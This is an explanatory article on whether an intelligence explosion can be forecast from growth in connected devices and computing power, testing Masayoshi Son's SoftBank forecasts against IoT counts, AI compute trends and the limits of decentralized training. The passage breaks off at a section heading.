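# Can an intelligence explosion be forecast from the growth of connected devices and computing power?

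## What is the argument, and who has made it?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI, so that each gain brings the next one sooner. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in his 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and human intelligence would soon be left far behind. Writers today mostly call such a machine a superintelligence, meaning one that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

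Another argument reaches a similar conclusion from the growth of hardware. Its most prominent advocate is Masayoshi Son, founder and chief executive of SoftBank, a Japanese technology investment group. Since 2015 Son has told shareholders, customers and engineers that the spread of chips and connected devices leads to machine intelligence far beyond the human level. He calls the moment when machines overtake people the Singularity, a word other writers often also use for the very fast change they expect around that moment. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, a director of engineering at Google, had for years been predicting about 2045, a date close to Son's, according to Sabin's *There's a New Prediction for the Singularity*.

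### The terms

In this debate, a connected device is an everyday object with a chip and a network link, such as a thermostat or a car. Together these objects make up the Internet of Things (IoT), which Reuters' *SoftBank Predicts Big Things for ARM’s Internet of Things Business* (2017) describes as a network of devices "other than computers and smartphones" that collect and exchange data. Forecasters also usually count these devices separately from phones and computers.

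Compute is the amount of calculation that a system has available or that a task uses. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Adding or multiplying two decimal numbers takes one FLOP. FLOP/s is the speed of calculation in operations per second. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day.

Most of the compute behind a modern AI model goes into training it and then running it, a stage called inference. The model is a very large formula whose output depends on internal numbers called parameters. In training, developers run data through the formula and repeatedly adjust the parameters to reduce its errors.

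Moore's law is the oldest of the hardware trends. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year. In 1975 he revised the period to two years, and a popular version puts it at 18 months. Despite the name, it is an observation about how many transistors (tiny electronic switches) manufacturers can fit on a chip, and it doesn't describe how people use them.

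### Son's case on SoftBank's slides

SoftBank's presentations allow a reader to follow Son's reasoning almost picture by picture. On 30 July 2015 SoftBank (2015) presented AI, smart robots and the IoT as three fields of growth for the company, remarked that the information revolution would bring more than company growth, and then put up the word "Singularity". By 12 November SoftBank (2015) had made the connection explicit. The same three fields were now the "Keys of Singularity", with curves that ran to 2040:

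- The number of transistors would rise from 3 billion in 2010 to 30 billion in 2018, Son's figure for the cells of a human brain, and then to 3 quadrillion in 2040.
- Connected devices would go from 13 billion, about two per person, to 10 trillion, or a thousand per person.
- Smart robots would come to outnumber people, of whom there would be 10 billion.

In July 2016, SoftBank (2016) also expressed the outcome as an IQ score. One slide shows the bell curve of human IQ, with the average at 100, Galileo at 185 and Leonardo da Vinci at 205. The next slide puts AI at 10,000, which SoftBank marked as an assumption. That score could hardly be measured, because IQ tests rank people against other people and nobody scores anywhere near it. With the usual 15 points to a standard deviation, it would be 660 standard deviations above the average.

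The fullest version dates from October 2016, a month after SoftBank completed its purchase of Arm, a company that designs the processors inside most small devices. SoftBank's deck for Arm's developer conference opens with the Cambrian explosion, the period 500 million years ago in which many of the main animal groups first appear in the fossil record. SoftBank counts "several species" before it and ten thousand after it. Son attributes the difference to the eye, which he says appeared first in the trilobite, an extinct sea animal. In his account, sensors led the brain to develop, the brain learned to recognise things and draw inferences, and evolution sped up. SoftBank then repeats the diagram of this process with IoT sensors in place of the eyes, AI in place of the brain, and cars, drones and robots providing movement.

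Working from figures by the network company Ericsson, SoftBank forecasts that IoT devices will overtake mobile phones in 2018 and reach 15.7 billion in 2021 and 275 billion in 2035. Its headline figure of "over 1 trillion" counts all devices shipped from 2016 to 2035, not the number in use at one date. It also forecasts that monthly data traffic between machines will grow about 2,450 times over twenty years, from 1 exabyte (a billion gigabytes), with each chip sending its data to the cloud (shared data centres). Two charts compare AI with people at recognising speech and images, and the image score is 96.4% for AI against 94.9% for people. Another slide multiplies AI by a trillion devices, and the next two read "Singularity" and "Birth of Super-intelligence".

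Son said little to explain this large step from one slide to the next. VentureBeat reports that he told the developers a trillion chips would aggregate "all kinds of data" and that "this will give us intelligence".

Four months later, at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, Son relied more on the comparison with the brain. He said that by 2047 a single chip would have an IQ of 10,000. As Sabin reconstructs the reasoning, neurons and transistors are both binary, turning on and off. People have had the same number of neurons for thousands of years, while the chip will have a million times more transistors within thirty years. Son concluded that a chip in a shoe will be smarter than the person wearing it. He put the number of neurons at 30 billion, though the usual estimate is 86 billion, and said that he was not worried about being exactly right. But Fierce Network quotes him as saying that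 the birth of superintelligence is "definitely happening in the next 30 years".

### The argument as five premises

Son presents his case through pictures and analogies, which makes it hard to see where one could disagree with it. Written out, it comes to this:

1. Connected devices multiply, to hundreds of billions in use and a trillion built by 2035.
2. The chips in these devices, and the data they collect, can work as one pool.
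3. Sensing plus enough data yields intelligence, as the eye (on Son's account) yielded the brain.
4. Hardware that exceeds the brain's yields intelligence that exceeds the brain's.
5. The result arrives as a sudden burst, an explosion.

The growth of devices is a plain forecast, which anyone can check against later counts. SoftBank's own forecasts already sit badly together. To get from 275 billion devices in 2035, the figure of October 2016, to the 10 trillion that SoftBank had forecast for 2040 a year earlier, the number would have to double every year for five years. (SoftBank wrote of "things" in one deck and "IoT devices" in the other, so the definitions may differ somewhat.)

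Son's account of pooling is vaguer. The October 2016 slides show data flowing from chip to cloud. Sharing a calculation among a trillion small chips is a separate and much harder problem, and Son conflates the two when he speaks of chips "aggregating".

Son relies on the Cambrian analogy to get from data to intelligence. In July 2017 he was still promising an "information revolution" from AI combined with the data of billions of sensors, according to FinTech Futures' *Softbank gets hard for data-powered AI*. But Jennifer Belissent, an analyst at the research firm Forrester who heard the Barcelona speech, told Reuters straight afterwards that the number of new devices matters less than the analysis people can do with their data.

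Son has two independent arguments, one from sensing and one from brain hardware, and either could fail without affecting the other. If one chip in one shoe will have an IQ of 10,000, the other trillion devices are irrelevant. If pooled sensor data is enough to produce intelligence, no single chip has to come anywhere near a brain. Son tends to present the two arguments as one, so the device forecasts seem to answer doubts about the neuron count, and vice versa.

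The argument depends on three separate claims: that hardware is growing, that more hardware makes AI more capable, and that AI progress will feed on itself. Device and transistor counts are evidence only that hardware is growing. The premises about pooling, sensing and the brain concern whether more hardware makes AI more capable, and someone can accept all of SoftBank's growth curves while rejecting all those premises. The sudden burst requires AI progress to feed on itself, and neither the sensing argument nor the brain argument shows that it will.

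### Two meanings of "explosion"

Son mostly uses "explosion" to mean steep growth. "The Internet of Things explosion is coming," he told Arm's developers, according to VentureBeat, referring to the number of devices. In the July 2016 deck, SoftBank charted yearly shipments of Arm-based chips, which had reached 14.8 billion in 2015, and captioned the chart, in Japanese, as a continuation of "explosive growth".

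Growth of this sort is at most exponential, which means that the quantity doubles in a fixed time. SoftBank forecast a millionfold rise in transistors over thirty years, which is about twenty doublings, or one every 18 months. This is the popular version of Moore's law extended to 2040. The count grows by the same factor each year, about 1.6, so nothing in the curve distinguishes 2018 from any other year. It is only the year when the count passes 30 billion, the threshold Son chose. If he had chosen 86 billion, the count would have passed it a little over two years later.

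(SoftBank's three points do not quite lie on one exponential, in fact. A tenfold rise from 2010 to 2018 means a doubling every 29 months, and the further rise of a hundred thousand times by 2040 means one every 16 months. The forecast thus assumes that chip progress will speed up considerably.)

In I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, a machine uses its intelligence to design its successor, so the time to the next doubling shrinks as the machines improve. If human engineers did all the design work, transistor counts could double on schedule for decades without an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. An AI could also conceivably begin to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips. Whether self-improvement would accelerate depends on how hard each further improvement is to find, which is as much a mathematical question as an engineering one.

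Son takes the word "explosion" from the Cambrian explosion, which fits neither meaning very well. Animal life diversified over millions of years, and no species designed its successors.

In the October 2016 deck, the devices shape the AI and the AI speeds up "human evolution", but no AI designs another AI. In Sabin's account of the Barcelona speech, AI can continuously improve itself by 2047, but as something a superintelligence will do after reaching an IQ of 10,000. Son had not yet made self-improvement the reason superintelligence arrives.

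### Son's case by 2026

That changed over the following decade, and so did the dates. In June 2024 Quartz reported that Son expected human-level AI within three to five years, and superintelligent models that would work together like the neurons of a brain. AI models had replaced household objects as the parts of the larger mind. In December 2025 he told an audience in Tokyo that nothing was stopping the process: "The funding is coming, chips are coming, models are evolving". Observer's *Masayoshi Son ‘Crying’ Over Nvidia Sale as SoftBank Doubles Down on A.I* (2025) reports that he also predicted there that AI could be 10,000 to 100,000 times smarter than people "in the coming decades".

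Six months later, in June 2026, Son told CNBC that superintelligence would come in about two years, according to Quartz (2026). He had earlier said ten years in public, while privately thinking four. The revision is bigger than it looks from those numbers, because Son defines artificial superintelligence as 10,000 times smarter than a human, according to The Standard's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI' says SoftBank's Son*. In December he had placed that level decades away, at least in Observer's paraphrase, and he now expected it by 2028. He has not offered a unit for measuring "times smarter", so it is hard to say what would count as the forecast coming true.

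The cause he gave in June was also new. After talks with OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and its engineers, Son said that one OpenAI model was designing a future one. He said that once "model generates [the] next model", the result would be "exponentially smarter than all of us". According to Asianet Newsable, he left the engineers out because people will no longer be smart enough for the job. This is the argument Good made sixty-one years earlier, and it does not involve sensors or a trillion devices.

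It is less clear than Son suggested how much of this had already happened. OpenAI would not discuss unreleased models with a reporter and pointed instead to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. According to Quartz, the team behind that model had used early builds of it to diagnose its own training runs, oversee deployment and evaluate test results. In that work, AI was helping people to build AI. The rival developer Anthropic sets a higher bar for what researchers call recursive self-improvement. It requires a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and said it had not built one. Son's claim goes further than anything OpenAI was willing to confirm, and it rests on private conversations. But both companies acknowledge the direction he describes. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged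 into its codebase as of May 2026.

In July 2026 Son was still forecasting in very large numbers, describing a society in 2040 with 100 trillion AI agents, programs that make their own decisions, act and communicate with one another. GDN Online quotes him on a move from "a human-centric world to an agent-centric world". SoftBank once forecast a population of 10 billion for that year, which would mean 10,000 agents per person, ten times the thousand connected things per person on the 2015 slide. In both forecasts machines far outnumber people, but the agents are software rather than physical objects. Adding an agent also costs much less than adding a thermostat, since another copy needs only compute to run on, so the number of agents depends largely on data-centre capacity.

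SoftBank's strategy has changed in the same way. *CEO Message* (Son, 2026) lists four requirements for superintelligence: AI models, semiconductors, the data centres and power to run them, and robots. The list keeps two of the "Keys of Singularity", AI and robots, but drops the IoT. Son did mention everyday devices in his latest remarks, on 18 November 2026, when he said that Arm could link powerful data-centre processors with the small chips that run AI agents in ordinary objects (reported in Chinese in ITHome's *孙正义坦言未投资 Anthropic 是个“错误”，软银对此深感遗憾*). But he now presents these devices as a place where AI runs, whereas in 2016 he presented them as what would bring it about.

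### SoftBank's stake in the forecast

Son has a large financial stake in these predictions. SoftBank owns roughly 90% of Arm, according to Bloomberg's *Masayoshi Son Calls AI Bubble Talk an ‘Insult,’ Delays Retiring*. By October 2026 it had also put $64.6 billion into OpenAI for a stake of about 13%, and Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026) describes how much of the group's expansion is funded by borrowing. For example, Arm shares secure a $25 billion loan facility, and if their price falls, the borrower may have to put up cash or repay early.

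Son has openly linded his forecasts to SoftBank's investments. The July 2016 deck moves from the birth of superintelligence to the IoT, and then to Arm as the key player of the IoT era. In Barcelona he said of the transistor forecast, "This is why I spent $32 billion to acquire ARM", Reuters reported. The cause he gives for superintelligence has also tracked SoftBank's portfolio rather closely. He named connected devices when SoftBank had just bought Arm, which designs their chips, and models that build models once SoftBank had tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI.

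None of this makes a premise false. The first Singularity slides came out about a year before the Arm purchase, so the belief may well have led to the investment. Son also says things that don't help to sell shares. Constantin (2026), in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands*, reports that he warned in Kyoto in October 2026 that superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous". His financial interest is still a good reason to ask how he reached his numbers, which he sometimes doesn't explain. At the July 2026 event he said that AI would need $5 trillion of investment a year by 2040, and that this would be affordable if AI revenue reached 20% of world output. Stanciuc (2026), in *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040*, points out that he did not say how he had arrived at the $5 trillion.

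## How fast have connected devices and AI computing grown?

Son's first premise depends on his device forecasts. They are easier to check than his $5 trillion figure because SoftBank put them on slides and usually named its data sources.

SoftBank changed both its numbers and what it counted from one talk to the next. In July 2015, SoftBank (2015) used 2011 data from Cisco, a network equipment maker, to forecast 50 billion devices in 2020 and 10 trillion in 2040. Fifteen months later, SoftBank (2016) used Ericsson's data and counted only the IoT. In Barcelona, according to Fortune (2017), Son promised that Arm would deliver about a trillion IoT chips over twenty years. Arm went back to counting devices in June 2017, when Sparks (2017) forecast in *White Paper* that manufacturers would build a trillion of them from 2017 to 2035.

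| Source | Date | Forecast | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | July 2015 | 50 billion in 2020 | Devices in use, apparently with phones and computers |
| SoftBank | July 2015 | 10 trillion in 2040 | The same |
| SoftBank | October 2016 | 15.7 billion in 2021 | IoT devices in use |
| SoftBank | October 2016 | 275 billion in 2035 | IoT devices in use |
| SoftBank | October 2016 | Over 1 trillion, 2016 to 2035 | IoT devices built |
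| Fortune | February 2017 | About 1 trillion in 20 years | IoT chips from Arm |
| Sparks | June 2017 | 1 trillion, 2017 to 2035 | IoT devices built |

A single device can contain many chips, so a trillion chips would amount to far fewer than a trillion devices. One SoftBank slide, for example, lists thirteen jobs that Arm-based chips do in a car, from the airbag to the GPS.

The 2015 forecasts start from 12.5 billion devices in 2010. Ericsson counted only 4.6 billion IoT devices in 2015, so the older figure almost certainly includes phones and computers. Even with those included, the first of these forecasts to fall due, SoftBank's 50 billion, was far too high. IoT Analytics' *State of IoT 2022* (2022) reports 12.2 billion IoT devices in 2021 after growth of 8%, which implies about 11.3 billion in 2020. Adding the roughly 10 billion phones, computers and tablets that Ericsson expected for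 2021 gives a total of about 22 billion for that year, less than half of SoftBank's forecast.

### The count for 2021

The forecast for 2021 was much more accurate. Ericsson's *Internet of Things to overtake mobile phones by 2018* (2016) predicted that the number of IoT devices would grow 23% a year, to nearly 16 billion. Ericsson defined a connected device as a physical object with the software for two-way communication over a network, so a tag that only transmits doesn't count.

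Ericsson (2021) put the total for the forecast year at 14.6 billion, 7% below its forecast. *IoT market update*, from GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade body, gives 15.1 billion for the same year. IoT Analytics' figure of 12.2 billion was 22% below the forecast. Ericsson was assessing its own forecast, but even a 22% shortfall is respectable for a prediction made five years ahead.

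### Where the 275 billion came from

SoftBank's figure for 2035 is Ericsson's growth rate held constant for another fourteen years. Ericsson's figures rise from 4.6 billion in 2015 to 15.7 billion in 2021, which is growth of 22.7% a year. Twenty years at that rate multiply 4.6 billion by 60, which gives SoftBank's 275 billion. The same method reproduces SoftBank's 2035 figures for mobile phones (13.5 billion) and for computers and tablets (2.1 billion). The slide therefore contains no information about the years after 2021 beyond the assumption that growth would not slow down.

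Growth in Ericsson's counts slowed from about 21% a year between 2015 and 2021 to about 11% a year between 2021 and 2025. Ericsson's *IoT connections outlook* gives a total of 22.3 billion at the end of 2025, compared with about 36 billion on SoftBank's curve.

The cumulative figure needs a second strong assumption, that a device lasts only about eighteen months. With shipments growing at 22.7% a year, only a lifetime that short would let manufacturers build a trillion devices and have 275 billion in use at the end, or 3.6 built for each one still working. According to Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow* (2026), 21 billion devices were in use at the end of 2025 and manufacturers shipped 5 billion that year, so the average device must stay in service for more than four years.

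### What analysts now expect

For 2035, Transforma Insights forecasts 48 billion devices in use. GSMA Intelligence's *IoT market outlook to 2035*, updated in March 2026, has 52.9 billion, and IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025) gives the forecast of IoT Analytics as more than 50 billion. The table sets them beside SoftBank's curve, in billions of devices in use. (The two middle figures in SoftBank's row come from applying its growth rate to the years between its own figures.)

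| | 2021 | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson | 14.6 | 22.3 | 47.1 (2031) | – |
| IoT Analytics | 12.2 | 21.1 | 39 | over 50 |
| GSMA Intelligence | 15.1 | – | 40.8 | 52.9 |
| Transforma Insights | – | 21 | – | 48 |
| SoftBank (2016) | 15.7 | about 36 | about 99 | 275 |

These forecasts agree more closely than the counts behind them. The counts differ partly because firms include different types of network link. In *IoT forecast*, Saunders and Kasujee (2026) predict only 8.4 billion connections by 2034, well under half of what the other firms count today, because they include only mobile networks and low-power long-range networks. Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and other short-range links make up about 80% of Transforma's total. Transforma forecasts 8.8 billion long-range devices in 2035, so the two forecasts nearly match when they use the same definition.

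Some differences between the firms' figures are harder to explain. Ericsson counted 4.5 billion IoT devices on mobile networks at the end of 2025 and Transforma counted 2.4 billion, though their totals for all devices are within about 6% of each other. Transforma expects consumers to own 56% of devices in 2035, while GSMA Intelligence expects businesses to own 69%. GSMA Intelligence's growth rate of 8% a year to 2030 also implies about 24 billion devices in 2023, which is 1.6 times the 15.1 billion it had earlier reported for 2021. It seems more likely that the firm changed its method than that the number of devices grew that much in two years. The agreement on roughly 21 billion devices today is therefore partly luck, and a margin of error of several billion either way seems sensible.

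These firms don't have an especially good record either. In 2022 IoT Analytics forecast about 27 billion devices for 2025 because it expected growth to pick up once the chip shortage eased, but the actual count was almost 6 billion lower. Its 2018 forecast for 2025 was only 400 million too high. SoftBank's figure is more than five times the current forecasts, which is too large a gap for an error like the 2022 one to explain.

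### Reaching 275 billion, or a trillion

The number of connected devices in use would have to grow about 29% a year to go from 21 billion at the end of 2025 to 275 billion ten years later. Transforma forecasts growth of 9% a year. Even from 2015 to 2021, when the market was much smaller and fast growth was easier, the number rose by only 21% a year.

Analysts expect growth in connected devices to slow. According to IoT Business News, IoT Analytics forecasts growth of about 13% a year until 2030 and slower growth afterwards, because fewer unconnected objects will be worth connecting. GSMA Intelligence puts the rate after 2030 at 5%. When a product spreads through a population, growth usually looks exponential early on, then slows as fewer potential buyers remain.

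The trillion-device forecast looks less accurate. Transforma expects yearly shipments to rise from 5 billion in 2025 to 10.4 billion in 2035. At a constant growth rate, shipments over those eleven years would total about 81 billion. Even if manufacturers also shipped 5 billion devices every year from 2016 to 2024, which is surely too many for a growing market, the total would be 126 billion, about an eighth of a trillion. To reach a trillion by 2035, manufacturers would have to ship about 95 billion devices a year from 2026 on, nineteen times as many as in 2025.

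Arm's forecast looks more accurate for revenue than for device numbers. Sparks expected buyers to spend $750 billion on connectivity modules for the trillion devices, or 75 cents a device. He also expected yearly spending on modules and data services to reach $1 trillion by 2035. Transforma forecasts IoT revenue of $866 billion for that year. The two measures differ slightly in scope, since Transforma includes the applications that run on the devices. Still, the market may reach roughly the size Arm forecast, with far fewer devices and more revenue from each.

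### What the devices are

Transforma Insights forecasts that by 2035 the largest groups of connected devices will be inventory management, mostly electronic shelf labels (small screens that show prices in shops), and audio-visual equipment such as televisions and smart speakers. It expects portable electronics, building automation and lighting to come next, with over 3 billion devices each.

A device count gives each of these the same weight as a car, although they differ greatly even as sources of data. According to Ericsson, the Nordic network operator Telia found that a connected car on a 4G network used about 1 gigabyte a month, while an older smart meter used 10 megabytes, a hundredth as much.

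Very few connected devices have a dedicated AI accelerator, a chip or part of a chip built for the arithmetic that AI models use. IoT Analytics (2026) estimates that less than 1% of the 21.1 billion devices had one at the end of 2025, or at most about 210 million. It expects the share to rise steeply, so the 2025 figure is a poor guide to 2035. But much of the growth in device numbers will come from cheap devices such as shelf labels, which have no obvious use for an accelerator.

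### Growth in AI computing

Most AI computing happens on specialised chips in data centres. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates sales of these chips from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press. It measures them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that running all these chips would take over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes.

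Like SoftBank's trillion, this is a running total of chips sold, and some of them may not yet be installed in a data centre or may already be out of service. The difference between chips sold and chips in use matters less here, because so much of the total is new. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so two thirds of the stock at the end of that year had been added during it. The total also leaves out smaller chip designers, though Epoch AI believes that the five it covers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of AI computing power.

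The newest sales figures, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated on 5 November 2026), show that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI found that growth was faster in 2023, at a factor of roughly six a year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Signs of further slowing since 2024 are not statistically significant, and Epoch AI thinks they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, shows up in its sales.

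AI computing power is growing through both more chips and more powerful ones. Epoch AI estimates that between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000. The average chip was also about 20% more powerful, so the combined computing power of these shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom's third-quarter shipments alone equaled more than an eighth of the AI computing power Epoch AI had counted worldwide up to January.

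A second series follows the largest clusters, in which thousands of chips in one place work on a single task. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the performance of the leading clusters grew 2.5 times a year from 2019 to 2025. The record holder in March 2025, Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had over 50 times the performance of Summit, the leader in 2019 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. (A footnote gives Summit 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s and Colossus 2.0 × 10^20, a ratio of less than six. The first exponent is probably a slip, since 3.5 × 10^18 fits the text.)

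A fiftyfold increase in about six years is roughly a doubling each year, noticeably slower than 2.5 times a year, probably because Summit was unusually large for its time. Pilz and colleagues found several systems from 2017 and 2018 that lay well above the later trend. They measured performance as the maximum that chip makers advertise, which real workloads don't reach. Some of the growth also comes from less precise arithmetic, because over these years developers moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit ones, which chips handle faster.

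The compute used to train a single model has grown fastest of all. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year for the largest language models, doubling every 5.2 months. Training compute can grow faster than the clusters because it equals computing speed multiplied by training time, and Epoch AI found that training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. If clusters grow 2.5 times a year and runs lengthen 1.4 times, training compute would grow 3.5 times a year. The rest of the growth may come from training on several clusters at once or using the chips more efficiently, or the gap may arise because the figures cover different years.

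### Two trends at very different speeds

The growth rates for devices in this table follow from the counts and forecasts above, and those for AI computing are the published estimates.

| Quantity | Period | Growth factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoT devices in use (Ericsson) | 2021–2025 | 1.11 | 6.5 years |
| IoT devices in use (IoT Analytics) | 2021–2025 | 1.15 | 5 years |
| IoT devices in use, forecast (Transforma Insights) | 2025–2035 | 1.09 | about 8 years |
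| IoT devices in use, forecast (SoftBank) | 2015–2035 | 1.23 | 3.4 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter (Epoch AI) | since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| World stock of AI computing (Epoch AI) | 2025 | 3 | 7.6 months |
| Performance of the largest clusters (Pilz and colleagues) | 2019–2025 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Training compute of the largest language models (Epoch AI) | trend as of November 2026 | 5 | 5.2 months |

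The number of connected devices rose by between a half and three quarters from 2021 to 2025. At the current rate, sales of AI computing grow by as much in six or seven months. Even SoftBank's failed forecast would have been slow by this standard. If AI chip sales kept up their pace for ten years, they would grow nearly ten thousand times, while Transforma expects the number of devices to grow 2.3 times. (Money and electricity may well stop the first trend long before that.)

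The two trends also have different causes. The number of connected devices grows when people find it worth connecting more objects, such as lamps or price tags, and the supply of such objects is finite. AI computing grows when a fairly small number of companies spend more on data centres and when chip designers improve their products, and both have been happening at once. A forecaster can therefore infer very little about one trend from a boom in the other.

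Son's first premise, as he stated it, is false by a wide margin on current forecasts. Hardware for AI has nevertheless grown very fast in data centres, whose computing power isn't charted on any of the slides in his 2016 presentation. People who dismissed the forecast of a trillion devices at the time were right, but would have been wrong to conclude that computing power for AI would grow slowly too. It is just as easy today to make the opposite mistake of treating record sales of AI chips as support for a theory about billions of sensors. The data-centre trend could support Son's original argument only if the small chips in connected devices added substantially to the same pool of computing, which depends on how well they can work together.

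## Can connected devices be joined into one powerful AI?

Son's second premise requires the chips in connected devices to work as one pool. For that to happen, the devices would need to have a useful amount of computing power in total, and an AI system would need to be able to use that power even though it is spread across millions of places.

### How much computing power the devices hold

Nobody seems to have measured the combined speed of the world's connected devices, so any total rests on assumptions. Many of the devices are cheap objects such as shelf labels and meters, which run on a microcontroller, a small chip with its own processor and memory. If the average device performs 10^8 operations a second, about one for each tick of a 100-megahertz clock, the 21 billion devices now in use would together perform 2.1 × 10^18 operations a second. A data-centre accelerator such as the H100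 performs about 10^15, so all the devices together would equal about 2,100 accelerators.

By January 2026, chip makers had sold the equivalent of more than 15 million accelerators, roughly 7,000 times as many. On this assumption, even Son's trillion devices would equal only 100,000 accelerators.

The average leaves out the few devices, at most about 210 million, that have their own AI accelerator. If each performed 10^12 operations a second, together they would match 210,000 data-centre accelerators and have a hundred times the computing power of all the microcontrollers combined.

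Together, phones have far more computing power. If each performed 10^12 operations a second, five billion phones would equal 5 million accelerators, a third of the January total. Newer phones are advertised as faster than that for low-precision arithmetic, and many older ones are slower.

Only some phones would be available at any moment. *Can decentralized phone networks power the AI revolution?* (Comben, 2026) describes Acurast, a working network that more than 335,000 phones have joined. About 40,000 of them, or 12%, are fully active on an average day. If the same share of five billion phones were active, they would supply the equivalent of 600,000 accelerators. Acurast's co-founder, Alessandro De Carli, claims that the network's active phones match about 2,340 high-end servers, or one server for every 17 phones. The phones' jobs include collecting web pages and running trained AI models,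 which each phone can do without waiting for others.

### Why the sum doesn't work like a data centre

Training a large model is much harder to spread out, because the machines have to keep agreeing on the parameters. In the standard method, each step goes like this:

1. Each machine holds a copy of all the parameters and takes a different batch of training text.
2. It runs the text through the model, measures the error and works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce it. This produces one correction for every parameter.
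3. The machines exchange their corrections and average them.
4. Every machine applies the same average to its copy, and the next step begins.

A training run repeats this tens or hundreds of thousands of times. In a data centre the exchange is quick. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips that update each other several times a second. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the links that allow this carry hundreds of gigabytes a second inside a server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers.

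A home connection is thousands of times slower. If a model has 100 billion parameters and each correction is stored in 2 bytes, every machine must send 200 gigabytes at each step. Over an uplink of 20 megabits a second this takes about 22 hours, and the machine still has to download the average. A run of 100,000 steps would need about 250 years for the uploads alone. In a similar calculation, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gets 5,000 years for a model of 671 billion parameters, with 4-byte corrections and a faster uplink of 60 megabits a second.

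A million extra phones would let the network process more text in each training step, but the step would take just as long. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a phone performing 10^12 operations a second would need about 41 minutes to process one text of 4,096 tokens. Each phone would then spend 22 hours uploading its list of corrections, which is equally long however many machines share the work.

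Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, even in data centres, moving data between chips will start to limit training runs beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

The phone in this example couldn't hold the model. The parameters alone take up 200 gigabytes, many times a phone's working memory, and training needs several times more for the corrections and other running values. A microcontroller might have half a megabyte of memory, so storing one copy of the parameters would take 400,000 of them.

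Training becomes less reliable as machines are added, because a step can't finish until every machine has sent its results. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of its large model Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100 GPUs. Unexpected faults interrupted the training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, even though Meta controlled all the hardware. If a million phones each dropped out once a month, the network would lose one every 2.6 seconds.

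Small chips also use more energy for the same work. Running 15 million H100-equivalents takes over 10 gigawatts, or nearly 700 watts each, so 2,100 of them need about 1.4 megawatts. If a working microcontroller draws a tenth of a watt, the 21 billion devices would need 2.1 gigawatts to do the same arithmetic, about 1,500 times as much. Phones drawing 4 watts each would use only around six times as much energy as data-centre chips, not counting the energy needed to send data. De Carli says that phones offer "unmatched compute efficiency", which may be true of the general-purpose jobs on his network but probably not of AI training.

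### Work that divides easily

None of this stops scattered machines from doing useful work when the problem suits them. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, is the best example. In early 2020 it turned to the virus that causes COVID-19, and in under three months it grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2020), in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, conservatively estimate its peak at 1.01 exaFLOPS (1.01 × 10^18 FLOP/s), from about 280,000 graphics processors (GPUs) and 4.8 million processor cores. This was five times the peak they give for the supercomputer Summit. (They rate Summit far lower than the AI figure in the previous section, because most scientific computing uses more precise arithmetic.)

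Folding@home could do this because its researchers had found ways to split a long simulation into short ones that run independently. A volunteer's computer contacts the server at the start and end of each piece of work and calculates alone in between, for tens of minutes to a few days. If it drops out, the others continue. The project simulated 0.1 seconds of protein motion, while a typical study at the time simulated a few millionths of a second for one protein.

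Epoch AI gives Folding@home's highest speed as 2.43 exaFLOPS, equal on paper to that of only about 2,400 modern AI accelerators. A network at that speed could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, if training could be divided among devices as easily as protein simulation. Epoch AI compares this to the scale of GPT-4, a 2023 model.

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models, can be divided among machines fairly well. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Separate machines can generate the attempts, using copies of the model that are a few steps out of date. According to Epoch AI, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Generating the attempts took four times as much computing as the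 training itself. However, Prime Intellect went back to centralised training for the larger INTELLECT-3.

### Exchanging corrections less often

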